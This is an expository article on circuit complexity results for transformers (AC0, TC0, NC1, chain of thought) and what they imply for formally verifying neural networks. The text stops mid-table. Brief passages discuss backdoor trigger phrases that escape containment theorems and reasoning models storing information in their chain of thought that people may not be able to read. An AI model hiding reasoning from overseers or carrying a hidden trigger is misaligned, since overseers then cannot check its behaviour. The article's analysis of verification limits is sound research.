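# What circuit complexity results imply for formally verifying neural network behavior

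## Circuits, neural networks and what it means to verify one

Circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, classifies problems by how many gates and layers of gates a logic circuit needs to solve them. Formal verification means proving, rather than testing, that a system meets an exact requirement on every input. A neural network without loops is a kind of circuit, and since about 2020 researchers have used circuit complexity to work out what transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, can and cannot compute. These theorems are relevant to anyone who wants guarantees about such models, and Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, give "building trust in deployed transformer-based systems" as one reason for their work. But a theorem about what a class of networks can compute falls well short of proving what a particular network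 does.

### Boolean circuits

A Boolean circuit takes a fixed number of input bits, passes them through logic gates connected without loops, and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, which measures the total work. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how long the work takes if all gates that can run in parallel do so. For example, the circuit (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂) outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and it has four gates and depth three.

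A circuit handles inputs of only one length. To study a problem such as "does this string contain an odd number of 1s?", theorists use a circuit family, which has a separate circuit for each length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. The circuits in a family don't have to resemble one another, so a family can "solve" problems that no algorithm can. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues give an example in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* Take any undecidable set of strings made up only of 1s. There is just one such string at each length, so the right circuit is either the constant 0 or an AND of all the inputs. One gate per length is enough, because the answers are built into the choice of circuits. A uniformity condition rules this out by requiring a single program, usually one with memory proportional to log n, that writes out the circuit for any given n. Uniformity matters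 a good deal for theorems about what transformers can compute at all lengths, but much less for verifying one finished network.

Four classes of problems come up repeatedly. All four allow only circuits of polynomial size, meaning the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

| Class | Depth | Gates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AC0 | constant | AND, OR and NOT; AND and OR take any number of inputs |
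| TC0 | constant | the same, plus threshold gates |
| NC1 | proportional to log n | AND and OR with two inputs each, and NOT |
| P/poly | no limit | any of these |

Parity (is the number of 1s odd?) and majority (are more than half the bits 1?) show how the classes differ. Neither is in AC0. Writing parity directly as an OR of ANDs takes one AND for each input with an odd number of 1s, which is 512 for ten bits and 2ⁿ⁻¹ for n. Theorems from the 1980s show that no constant-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute parity with only polynomially many gates. With threshold gates, which output 1 when at least k of their inputs are 1, majority takes a single gate and parity takes a few layers. The parity circuit tests, for each odd k, whether at least k inputs are 1 but fewer than k + 1 are, then ORs the results. An NC1 circuit can instead compute parity by combining bits in pairs, which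 reduces 1,024 bits to one in ten rounds.

AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, and TC0 lies inside NC1. Whether TC0 and NC1 differ is an open problem. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes their separation as widely believed but unproven, and many statements of the form "transformers cannot do this" depend on that separation. The standard candidate for a problem in NC1 but outside TC0 is deciding whether a long list of shuffles of five objects returns every object to its starting place. A person can do this one shuffle at a time, since five objects have only 120 possible arrangements. The difficulty is doing it in a constant number of parallel rounds. At the other end of the range, P/poly contains every problem that an ordinary polynomial-time algorithm can solve.

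### Neural networks as circuits

A feedforward network is a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the result. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

ReLU units can easily imitate threshold gates. Merrill and Sabharwal give the example of a threshold gate that outputs 1 if at most three of its input bits are 1. For 110011 it outputs 0, because four bits are 1. Two ReLU units can compute the opposite gate, which outputs 1 if at least four of the six bits are 1, as max(0, s − 3) − max(0, s − 4), where s is the sum of the bits. This gives 0 when s is three or less and 1 when s is four or more, so for 110011 it gives 1 − 0 = 1. Both units have input weights of 1, and their biases are −3 and −4.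 Conversely, a network that stores its numbers in a fixed number of bits can be written as a Boolean circuit by expressing its additions and multiplications as gates.

ReLU networks can also compute with real numbers. Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) give a network with three hidden units that outputs the larger of two numbers, using the identity max(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂). Anyone can tell from the weights what this network does. The notes then give a second network of the same shape, with weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and 0.97, which outputs 3.049 on (3, 2) and 9.026 on (4, 9). These outputs suggest that it approximates the maximum, but this is not obvious from its weights.

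A transformer works on a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each position. Each layer has an attention step and a feedforward step. In the attention step, the layer computes, for each position, a score for every position it may draw information from, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the information from those positions. In the feedforward step, a small network, in the standard definitions a ReLU network, processes the vector at each position separately. Layers also add their results to the existing vectors and rescale them. Attention is good at counting. If all the scores are equal, the weighted average over a string of bits is the fraction of 1s, and comparing that fraction with one half gives majority.

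A transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is, so constant-depth circuits are the natural comparison. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that log-precision transformers, whose internal numbers have bit lengths proportional to the logarithm of the input length, lie in TC0.

The word "circuit" has a second meaning in interpretability, the study of how trained models work inside. There it means a part of a trained model that carries out a recognisable task, such as a few attention heads that together copy a name from earlier in the text. Merrill and Sabharwal note that this is not exactly the formal sense. Unlike a Boolean circuit, which is an exact mathematical object, an interpretability circuit is something a researcher finds in a network and may describe only roughly.

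### From a requirement to a satisfiability question

A specification states exactly what a network's outputs must satisfy for a given set of inputs. Verifying the network means deciding whether it meets the specification on every one of those inputs. Writing the specification is often the first obstacle. Bollig points out that nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that with such a definition there would be little need for the network. It is easier to specify that small changes to an image do not change its label, that a loan decision does not depend on gender or ethnicity, or that a small network gives the same answers as the large one it replaces.

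Suppose the specification for Bollig's noisy maximum requires the output to be within 0.1 of the larger input whenever both inputs are between 0 and 10. The network meets this requirement at (3, 2) and (4, 9), and on about 96 percent of the square of allowed inputs. At (10, 0), however, one hidden unit receives −1 and outputs 0, and without its contribution the network outputs 10.853. A handful of tests could easily miss the thin wedge of inputs where this happens.

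A proof has to cover the wedge. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and for any fixed on/off pattern the network is just a linear function, which is easy to check. Bollig's translation of a network into a logical formula encodes the same two cases for each unit: either the weighted sum is at most 0 and the output is 0, or the sum is positive and the output equals it. Because the formula uses only linear arithmetic and logical connectives, an algorithm can always decide whether it holds. But the number of cases grows quickly, from eight on/off patterns with three hidden units to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, with three hundred. Many of those patterns may be impossible to reach, but a verifier has to determine which.

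A requirement on a transformer can also be turned into a search for violations. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) gives the example of a transformer that should accept a string only if every key in it is followed by a value. If "name" and "age" are keys, the transformer may accept "name Ada age 36" but must reject "name age 36". It violates the requirement if it accepts any string in which a key has no value after it. A simple checker can recognise strings with a missing value by looking at neighbouring tokens. If an AND gate combines the checker's output with the transformer's, the requirement is violated exactly when some input makes the combined system output 1. Deciding whether such an input exists is the satisfiability problem, also known as non-emptiness. If there is none, the transformer meets the requirement. If there is one, it is a counterexample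 that anyone can confirm with one run.

Satisfiability is among the simplest questions one can ask about all inputs, so proofs that it is hard carry over to more elaborate specifications. Sälzer and colleagues specify that such impossibility results apply only to verification methods that are fully automatic, sound (they never pass a faulty network) and complete (they always settle the question). The results don't rule out a verifier that sometimes answers "don't know", but such a verifier leaves some good networks without a certificate. Testing can expose a fault, but it can't show that there is none without trying every input.

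### Three questions that are easy to confuse

What a class of networks can compute, how much computation one run takes, and how much computation it takes to prove something about all inputs are separate questions, and answering one often gives little information about the others. Expressivity bounds, such as the theorem that places log-precision transformers in TC0, limit what every network in a class can compute, whatever its weights. A single run takes a modest amount of computation for all the networks discussed so far. In a transformer, the number of scores in each attention step grows with the square of the input length, which is still polynomial.

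It can be hard to prove things about a circuit even when the circuit is fast to run and limited in what it can compute. One example is an AND of many ORs, where each OR reads a few input bits or their negations. Polynomial-size circuits of this form are in AC0 and cannot even compute parity. A laptop can evaluate one with 300 inputs almost instantly, but deciding whether any input makes it output 1 is SAT, the classic hard problem of computer science. The same question is easy for an OR of ANDs, because it is enough to find one AND that does not require some bit to be both 0 and 1. Both forms can express every Boolean function if their size is unlimited, so the difficulty of analysis depends on how a function is written down as well as on which function it is.

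Complexity theory grades such costs on a ladder, roughly from easiest to hardest, with NP and coNP side by side on one rung.

| Class | A problem belongs here if |
| --- | --- |
| P | an algorithm solves it in polynomial time |
| NP | every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time |
| coNP | every "no" answer has such a proof |
| PSPACE | an algorithm solves it with polynomial memory, however long that takes |
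| NEXPTIME | every "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time |
| EXPSPACE | an algorithm solves it with exponential memory |
| Undecidable | (outside all the classes above) no algorithm answers every case correctly |

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, illustrates NP with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

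An input of reasonable length that violates a network's specification is a short proof that the network has a fault. Deciding whether a network has a fault is therefore typically in NP, and for ReLU networks it is NP-complete. The complementary problem, deciding whether a network is free of faults, is then in coNP. If NP and coNP differ, as most theorists believe, some correct networks have no short proof of correctness in any proof system.

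What these labels imply about running time depends on the class. Problems that are complete for NEXPTIME or EXPSPACE provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. For NP, coNP and PSPACE, the corresponding claim is a conjecture. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, but it is out of date to say that NP-complete problems probably take exponential time, because OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the standard form of SAT requires time exponential in the number of variables. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent, and that the proof of an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture then raised it to 96.

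None of this has made SAT easy in practice, or any harder. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that the new algorithm will never beat CDCL, the search method behind today's SAT solvers, which already handle many large instances from real work. All the rungs describe the worst case, and a particular network may be far from it.

### Two opposed hunches

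A device that can compute only a little is not always easy to verify, as the AND of ORs shows. Limited power does go with easy verification in finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of states. An algorithm can tell whether an automaton accepts at least one input in time proportional to the automaton's size. But even if the upper bounds limit a single pass through a transformer to what a TC0 circuit can do, that alone does not guarantee that every transformer is easy to verify. Limited power could still make verification easy for the networks that training produces.

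The opposite hunch, that any model worth having is too complex to verify, goes further than the evidence for it. Sälzer and colleagues exclude encoder–decoder transformers, which first read an input and then write an output token by token, from their study because these models are so expressive that almost all formal reasoning problems about them are undecidable. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow compares neural networks to arbitrary programs. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what an arbitrary program computes, and Fortnow writes that with neural networks too, we can for the most part only watch inputs and outputs. People have still proved particular programs correct, but usually programs that somebody wrote with a proof in mind, which is not how trained networks are made.

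## Theorems on what transformers can compute

Theorists have placed transformers in several circuit classes, depending mainly on what they assume about how attention chooses the positions it draws on and how many bits the model's internal numbers have. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results up to August 2026 and distinguishes three kinds of attention. Unique-hard attention copies from the one position with the highest score. Averaging-hard attention takes the plain average of all positions that tie for the highest score. Softmax attention gives every position a weight proportional to the exponential of its score, and is the only one of the three in wide use. Most of the theorems treat a transformer as a recogniser, which accepts or rejects each string. The strings it accepts form its language.

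### Hard attention and star-free languages

Hao, Angluin and Frank proved in 2022 that transformers with unique-hard attention recognise only languages in AC0, even if their numbers have unlimited precision. The extra precision doesn't help because few different vectors can occur. At the bottom layer a vector depends only on its token and its position, so with two symbols and 1,000 positions there are at most 2,000 possible vectors. A layer with one attention head combines the vector at a position with one vector copied from elsewhere, so it can produce at most 2,000 × 2,000, or four million, different combinations. After any fixed number of layers the count is still at most a fixed power of the input length, so a short label can represent each vector. To find the position a head attends to, a circuit only has to check which labels occur and that no label with a higher score occurs, which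 it can do with AND, OR and NOT gates.

AC0 is a slightly loose bound, since Kolaitis and Sengupta report that Barceló and colleagues found languages in AC0 that no such transformer recognises. Yang, Chiang and Angluin studied decoders, in which no position can draw on later ones. They showed that decoders with unique-hard attention and no positional encodings (vectors that mark each token's place) recognise exactly the star-free languages. These are the languages one can build from single letters by union, concatenation and complement, without the operation "repeat any number of times". Classical theorems show that first-order logic with an ordering of positions defines exactly the same languages, as does linear temporal logic. Engineers already use temporal logic to write requirements such as "every request eventually gets a reply". The key–value format from the previous section is star-free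 because temporal logic can express it as "always, if this token is a key, the next token is a value". Parity is not star-free, so these decoders cannot recognise it.

This result is the most useful one here for verification. Every transformer of this kind is equivalent to a temporal-logic formula and to a finite automaton, and algorithms for checking both have existed for decades. However, these transformers use an unrealistic form of attention, and the automaton can be enormously larger than the transformer.

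### How threshold gates simulate a layer

Merrill and Sabharwal's TC0 theorem covers softmax attention. It extended their earlier result with Noah Smith for averaging-hard attention, which they call saturated attention. The proof assumes that the whole vector at each position fits into c log n bits, where n is the input length and c is a constant, and builds a circuit layer by layer.

Most of the steps are table lookups. A function of c log n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can list them all. It has one AND gate for each possible input and, for each output bit, one OR gate that collects the inputs for which that bit is 1. The circuit has depth three, counting the NOT gates at the bottom. Multiplication, division and the exponential function can all be computed this way, because only the number of bits matters.

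An attention head then takes four steps:

1. For every pair of positions i and j, a lookup gives the exponential of the score between them. The circuit does this for all pairs in parallel.
2. For each i, the circuit adds up these numbers over all j.
3. A second lookup divides each number by that total, which gives the softmax weight, and multiplies the vector at j by it.
4. The circuit adds up the weighted vectors over all j.

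One more lookup computes the feedforward step, the rescaling and the addition of the old vector. If an addition circuit has depth D, a layer has depth 9 + 2D. A transformer with L layers has depth 3 + (9 + 2D)L, which does not depend on n. The extra 3 comes from looking up the initial vectors.

Only the additions need threshold gates. The n numbers to be added have about n log n bits in total, which is too many for a lookup table. The circuit shifts the numbers to a common scale so that each becomes a long integer, sums the integers with a standard constant-depth threshold construction, and cuts the result back to the allowed precision. AND, OR and NOT gates could not do this in constant depth and polynomial size, because the last binary digit of a sum of n bits is their parity, which such circuits cannot compute.

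The theorem establishes that a shallow, polynomial-size circuit exists, but the circuit constructed in its proof is too large for a verifier to analyse in practice. Even with c = 1 and n = 1,024, each score table has about a million rows, and there are about a million pairs of positions, so a single head takes about 10¹² gates. A model whose vectors hold 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each would need tables with 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ rows. A usable circuit would replace the tables with ordinary adders and multipliers, and Merrill and Sabharwal leave the construction of practical circuits to future work.

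### What rounding does to the bound

The proof also assumes exact addition with one rounding at the end, whereas real hardware rounds after each addition. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that rounding at each step makes the result depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, so adding 0.4 to 100 three times leaves 100. Adding the three small numbers first gives 1.2 and a total of 101. They proved that the TC0 bound still holds under step-by-step rounding for log-precision fixed-point numbers, but left the floating-point case open.

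Transformers whose numbers have a constant number of bits have a tighter proven bound, AC0. A running sum that can take only a fixed number of values behaves like a finite automaton. Rounded addition also preserves order, so a larger running sum never ends up below a smaller one when the same number is added to both. These additions therefore can't cycle between two values by swapping them, as an automaton that tracks odd and even must. Classical results show that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can simulate any automaton without such cycles.

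The same architecture can compute majority at every input length with log-precision numbers, but not with constant-precision ones. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a running count of 1s gets stuck at 256, because 257 needs nine significant bits and the format has eight. In the 32-bit format that hardware often uses for sums, the count gets stuck at 16,777,216. Log precision is arguably the better description of how models count in practice, because 16 million tokens is more than most can process at once, even though every real model has constant precision.

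### Padding and looping

An upper bound leaves open whether transformers can compute everything in the class. In 2025 two groups answered this for transformers that receive a polynomial number of blank tokens after the input, known as padding. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that log-precision transformers with averaging-hard attention and this padding recognise exactly the languages in TC0. Their proof uses the blanks as storage for evaluating a logical formula. For example, "some token occurs twice" means that some positions i and j, with i before j, hold the same token. For an input of n tokens, the model uses n² blanks to check every pair (i, j), one pair per blank. For each i, attention then averages the results over the blanks that share that i, and an average above zero means that a suitable j exists. A further layer does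 the same over i. Formulas with k variables need n^k blanks, and if the formulas may also include "for most pairs of positions", they define all of TC0.

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that with pause tokens, transformers of logarithmic precision compute exactly the functions in TC0. Their construction uses one pause token for each gate and each wire of a circuit. With constant precision, pause tokens give exactly AC0. Without pause tokens, transformers of constant precision and logarithmic width cannot compute all of AC0, because circuits of size n^k, for one fixed k, can simulate all of them, and some functions in AC0 need larger circuits. This argument holds even if a different transformer is used for each input length. In experiments, two-layer decoders learned parity with pause tokens and appeared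 unable to learn it without them.

Padding makes a transformer wider, and looping, which means running the same block of layers repeatedly, makes it deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that padded transformers recognise exactly the class TC^d when the number of loops is proportional to (log n)^d. TC^d is defined like TC0 but with circuit depth proportional to (log n)^d. Looping in proportion to log n is enough to evaluate Boolean formulas and to decide whether two points in a graph are connected. Allowing any power of log n gives NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve quickly.

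An exact characterisation of what transformers can compute helps verification but also shows its limits. If padded transformers can compute everything in TC0, then no theorem about the class as a whole can rule out an unwanted TC0 function. In their 2022 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal also built a transformer with 2d layers that takes a description of a threshold circuit of depth d, followed by input bits for the circuit, and outputs the circuit's answer. The weights are the same for every such circuit. If a specification covers all inputs that begin with one particular circuit, then checking whether this transformer ever outputs 1 on those inputs is equivalent to checking whether the circuit is satisfiable.

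### Chain of thought

All these bounds apply to transformers with a fixed or slowly growing number of layers. A model that writes intermediate tokens and reads them back runs all its layers again for each token, so the number of sequential steps grows with the number of tokens it writes. The table, which follows Kolaitis and Sengupta, shows how computational power grows with that number.

| Reasoning tokens | Attention | What log-precision decoders recognise |
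| --- | --- | --- |
| about log n | softmax | only languages in TC0 |
| about n | averaging-hard | every language decidable in linear time, and none that needs more than quadratic time |
| any polynomial in n | averaging-hard | exactly P |
| no limit | softmax | everything a Turing machine can recognise |

Li and colleagues prove that log n reasoning tokens add no computational power to a transformer with an input of length n. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are only n possible chains of thought. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which each token is what the model would have written. This argument fails for n reasoning tokens because the number of possible chains is exponential in n.

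Li and colleagues show that a transformer can simulate any circuit with T gates, however deep, using T reasoning tokens, even with constant-precision numbers. Each token is the output of one gate. The positional encoding at each step specifies the next gate's type and where its inputs are, attention fetches their values, and the feedforward step computes the result. Like their bounds, this construction allows a separate transformer for each input length. If the model writes a row of dots instead of gate outputs, it gets the extra width that London and Kanade describe but no extra depth.

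With no limit on the length of their reasoning, transformers are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any algorithm. For years all the proofs of this used hard attention, until *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof for softmax. The proof simulates counter machines, which store everything in a few whole numbers, because softmax attention can recover a counter's value by counting earlier tokens. To handle arbitrary inputs, the simulation needs relative positional encodings, which adjust attention scores according to the relative positions of two tokens. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) states that the number of tokens this simulation needs is exponential in the running time of the original algorithm, and that the precision it needs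 grows linearly with that time.

Their own construction is much closer to real models. It uses a number of tokens proportional to the running time, and rounding to bfloat16 is harmless for contexts up to about 10³⁸ tokens, but depth and width grow with the logarithm of the longest computation the model must handle. If the model can replace its reasoning with summaries and continue from those, the context only has to be as long as the algorithm's memory. In a test on Sudoku, small models with summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size with ordinary chains of thought failed beyond a certain length. Making these models larger helped, but moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference.

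These results imply that a model is harder to verify when it reasons at length. If the reasoning has no length limit, it is undecidable whether some input ever leads the model to accept, because the same question is undecidable for Turing machines. The question is decidable if the reasoning is limited to T tokens and a fixed rule chooses each token. A verifier can then unroll the model into T consecutive passes, but the resulting circuit is T times as deep as the circuit for a single pass.

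### Certifying that a model cannot do something

The upper bounds support one kind of guarantee about models that answer in a single pass. If a task lies outside TC0, no log-precision transformer solves it for every input length, whatever its weights. The proof covers every model in the class, so it doesn't require inspecting any of them.

Barrington proved in 1986 that any problem in NC1 reduces to the problem of the five shuffled objects from the previous section, by turning logic gates into shuffles. Suppose one list of shuffles has the net effect σ if condition A holds and no effect otherwise, and another has the net effect τ if B holds and no effect otherwise. To compute A AND B, we perform the first list, then the second, then undo the first, then undo the second. If A or B fails, everything cancels. If both hold, the net effect is σ, then τ, then σ undone, then τ undone. With five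 objects, we can choose σ and τ so that each moves all five in a single cycle and their combination does too. The combined list can then be used as an input to the next AND gate. (With four objects, repeated combinations of this kind eventually cancel to nothing.) Each layer of gates makes the list at most about four times as long, so a circuit of depth k log₂ n becomes a list of about n^(2k) shuffles, which is polynomial in n.

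If a single-pass transformer answered the shuffling question correctly at every length, the TC0 theorem would turn it into a family of constant-depth threshold circuits. Applying Barrington's translation to the input first would let those circuits solve every problem in NC1, so TC0 and NC1 would be equal. If they differ, every single-pass transformer gets some lists of shuffles wrong at infinitely many lengths, because if it failed at only finitely many, the circuit family could store the right answers for those lengths.

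Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of this task in which the answer is one of five numbers. Without written steps, the models mostly scored about 20 percent, the same as guessing. They did well when the partial result was written out after each shuffle.

Padding a transformer with filler tokens doesn't take it out of TC0. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, a reasoning model that correctly computes the result of a list of shuffles, whatever its length, must be storing information in its chain of thought. A person may not be able to read that information.

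The guarantee for shuffles depends on the conjecture that TC0 does not equal NC1. In August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open problem, and if those two classes were equal, TC0 would also equal NC1. Lists of open problems now go out of date quickly. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reports that in a single night in October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems. The solved problems Fortnow lists include the unique games conjecture but not a separation of TC0 from NC1.

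Some limits on what transformers can compute have been proved without relying on conjectures. No constant-precision transformer can compute parity for inputs of every length, because parity is provably outside AC0. A similar limit for log-precision transformers concerns the permanent of a square matrix, and it depends on uniformity. The permanent is a sum of products, with one product for every way of picking exactly one entry from each row and column. Merrill and Sabharwal note Allender's 1999 proof that TC0 circuits satisfying a particularly strict uniformity condition cannot compute the permanent. Their own 2022 theorem used a looser condition, but later proofs, the most recent by Chiang, place transformers in the strict version of the class. Together, these results imply that no single log-precision transformer can compute the permanent of matrices of every size in one pass.

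### How little such a certificate covers

These statements depend on the words "at every length". Brösamle and Eckstein show that for any automaton and any maximum length, there is a transformer that simulates the automaton perfectly up to that length in a single pass. It combines neighbouring results in pairs, like the NC1 circuit for parity, so doubling the maximum length requires only a constant number of extra layers. Every deployed model has a maximum input length, and the theorem allows it to be right on every input up to that length. A certificate of failure on lists of 1,000 shuffles would require a proof that circuits of the model's actual size and depth cannot handle them, and the known lower bounds for threshold circuits are much too weak for that.

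A transformer's failure to learn a task does not prove that transformers cannot compute it. A model that scores 20 percent may lack the capacity, or training may have missed weights that would work. Brösamle and Eckstein note that transformers are hard to train on automaton tasks even when a suitable transformer provably exists.

The more serious limitation for verification is that most specifications do not concern what a transformer cannot compute. For example, three transformers might be meant to accept a string only if every key has a value. One is correct, one overlooks the last key, and one accepts every string. All three languages are star-free, so even the smallest class in this section contains them, and no containment theorem can distinguish the correct model from the faulty ones. Nor can these theorems rule out most other unwanted behaviour. A circuit can detect a backdoor's trigger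 phrase with one AND gate for each place where the phrase could start and one OR gate to combine them. Under the usual conjecture, a single pass could not detect a trigger that depended on the outcome of a long list of shuffles, but an attacker has no reason to choose such a trigger.

Finally, the certificate covers only a single pass, not the system built around it. The bound for shuffles no longer applies once the model can write one token per shuffle in a chain of thought. It also does not apply if the model can use tools to run code, because a short program can process a list of any length.

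## Theorems on how hard threshold circuits are to analyse

A theorem that places a model in TC0 does not show that the model meets a specification, and it gives a verifier little help in the worst case, because shallow threshold circuits are not much easier to analyse than other circuits. Deciding whether a depth-two threshold circuit ever outputs 1 is NP-complete. For depth three, no published algorithm provably does much better than trying every input, and such an algorithm for all of TC0 would settle a famous open problem about what these circuits can compute.

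### Two layers are enough

A single threshold gate is easy to analyse. Its weighted sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is 1 and every other input is 0, so evaluating the gate on that one assignment shows whether it can ever output 1.

This shortcut no longer works when the circuit has a second layer. The clause "x₁ OR NOT x₂ OR x₃" is the same as the threshold gate "x₁ − x₂ + x₃ is at least 0", because the sum is −1 in the one case where the clause is false and 0 or more in every other case. A SAT formula with m clauses therefore becomes m threshold gates, plus a top gate that outputs 1 only when all m of them do. Since SAT is NP-complete, so is deciding whether some input makes a depth-two threshold circuit output 1. Williams (2018) points out in *New Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Circuits With Linear Threshold Gates* that these circuits correspond to neural networks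 with one hidden layer.

Deciding whether a threshold circuit can output 1 is NP-hard even with only two hidden gates, if the weights can be very large numbers. Such a circuit can encode subset sum, the problem of whether some of the numbers on a list add up to exactly t, which is NP-complete when the numbers have many digits. The weights are the numbers on the list, and the inputs choose which ones to add. One gate tests whether the chosen numbers add up to at least t, another tests whether they add up to at most t, and an AND gate combines the results. The problem is easy when the weights are short, because a verifier can go through the inputs one at a time and keep a list of the sums reached so far. But for k hidden gates with different weights, the verifier has to list combinations of k sums, and that list can grow exponentially with k.

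An AND of threshold gates is a 0-1 integer program, a set of linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. Williams gives a randomised algorithm that solves such programs faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. With polynomially many constraints and modest coefficients, it reduces the exponent from n to n minus a constant times n/log⁴ n. If that constant were 1, the saving would be a factor of two at n = 65,536. Commercial solvers do far better on many real problems, but they don't guarantee a speedup on every problem.

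### A circuit version of Rice's theorem

In the late 1990s Borchert and Stephan proved an analogue of Rice's theorem for properties that depend only on how many inputs a circuit accepts. Every such property is UP-hard, unless it is true of all numbers or of none. UP contains the problems in NP for which every "yes" answer has exactly one proof. Factoring whole numbers, phrased as a yes-or-no question, is one of them, so a fast algorithm for any of these UP-hard properties would also factor large numbers quickly. The analogue does not extend to all non-trivial properties of circuits, because some are easy to decide. For example, a single run decides whether a circuit accepts the all-zeros input.

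The core of the proof can be shown with the property "accepts at most 1,000 inputs" and a circuit C that accepts either one input or none. We build a larger circuit with one extra input bit. When that bit is 0, the larger circuit runs C on the remaining bits, and when it is 1, the larger circuit accepts exactly 1,000 fixed settings of those bits. The larger circuit therefore accepts 1,001 inputs if C accepts one and 1,000 if C accepts none, so a method for deciding the property also decides whether C is satisfiable. The same construction works for "accepts an even number of inputs" or "accepts a prime number of inputs", because the answer for each also changes between some number and the next. Valiant and Vazirani showed in 1986 that a fast method for deciding whether formulas with at most one solution are satisfiable would give fast randomised algorithms for all of NP, so the hardness is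 nearly as strong as NP-hardness.

For a circuit that detects violations of a specification, the theorem implies that relaxing the requirement from "no violations" to "at most 1,000 violations" doesn't help. Stating the tolerance as a fraction of all inputs can help, because sampling can estimate the fraction that violate the specification.

### How a faster verifier would prove a lower bound

Around 2010 Williams discovered that algorithms for analysing circuits lead to lower bounds, which are proofs that some problem needs large circuits. To prove a lower bound for a given class of circuits, it is enough to decide their satisfiability slightly faster than by trying all 2ⁿ inputs. Wu and Wang (2026), in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, give a recent version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows.

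1. The time hierarchy theorem supplies a problem that a machine can solve by guessing and checking in 2ⁿ steps but not in substantially fewer. There is one question for each n.
2. A standard translation turns the question for n into a SAT formula with roughly 2ⁿ clauses. The formula is so regular that a small circuit, given the number of a clause, outputs its three variables and their signs.
3. Suppose that every problem in E^NP has small circuits of the class in question. (E^NP contains the problems solvable in time 2^(cn), for some constant c, by an algorithm that can get instant answers to NP questions.) Such an algorithm can find the first satisfying assignment of the formula in dictionary order. Some small circuit C would then output bit i of that assignment when given i, so C would be a compressed copy of an exponentially long solution.
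4. A machine can guess C. It then combines three copies of C with the clause circuit from step 2 to make a circuit D, which takes the number of a clause and outputs 1 if the assignment violates that clause.
5. The machine checks that D never outputs 1. D has only slightly more than n inputs, so trying them all takes about 2ⁿ steps, and no contradiction arises. With a faster analysis algorithm, the machine would solve the problem from step 1 in less time than the hierarchy theorem allows. The supposition in step 3 must then be false.

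The last step is formal verification of the specification "outputs 0 on every input". The argument needs a sound verifier, because otherwise the machine might accept a bad guess. It also needs a proven bound on the verifier's running time that holds for every circuit the machine might guess.

For TC0, the algorithm would have to handle threshold circuits of every constant depth and polynomial size, and run faster than 2ⁿ time by a factor that outgrows every fixed power of n. This is a tiny improvement by practical standards. With 1,000 inputs there are about 10³⁰¹ cases to try, and a speed-up by a factor of n^(log n) would leave about 10²⁷¹. Such an algorithm would still imply that some problem in E^NP has no polynomial-size TC0 circuits, and the easy witness lemma extends this conclusion to NEXP.

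A faster verifier would only prove something that nearly all theorists already believe, so Williams's link does not make one unlikely to exist. Fortnow (2025), in *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits*, writes that it would be "incredibly surprising" if TC0 circuits could compute everything in NEXP, or even in P. The link does suggest that a general verifier with a proven speed-up will be hard to find, because finding one means solving a problem that has resisted decades of work. A verifier would not settle anything about NEXP if it were fast in practice but had no worst-case guarantee, handled only a narrow family of networks, or sometimes returned "don't know".

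### How far the algorithms reach

*Extend the nontrivial-SAT frontier past ACC0∘THR*, an entry in an online list of open problems, describes the state of the problem as of August 2026. In the table, δ is a small positive constant that can differ between rows, and a wire connects two gates or an input to a gate.

| Circuits with n inputs | Best published analysis |
| --- | --- |
| AND, OR and divisibility gates above one layer of threshold gates, constant depth | exact count of accepted inputs in time 2^(n − n^δ) |
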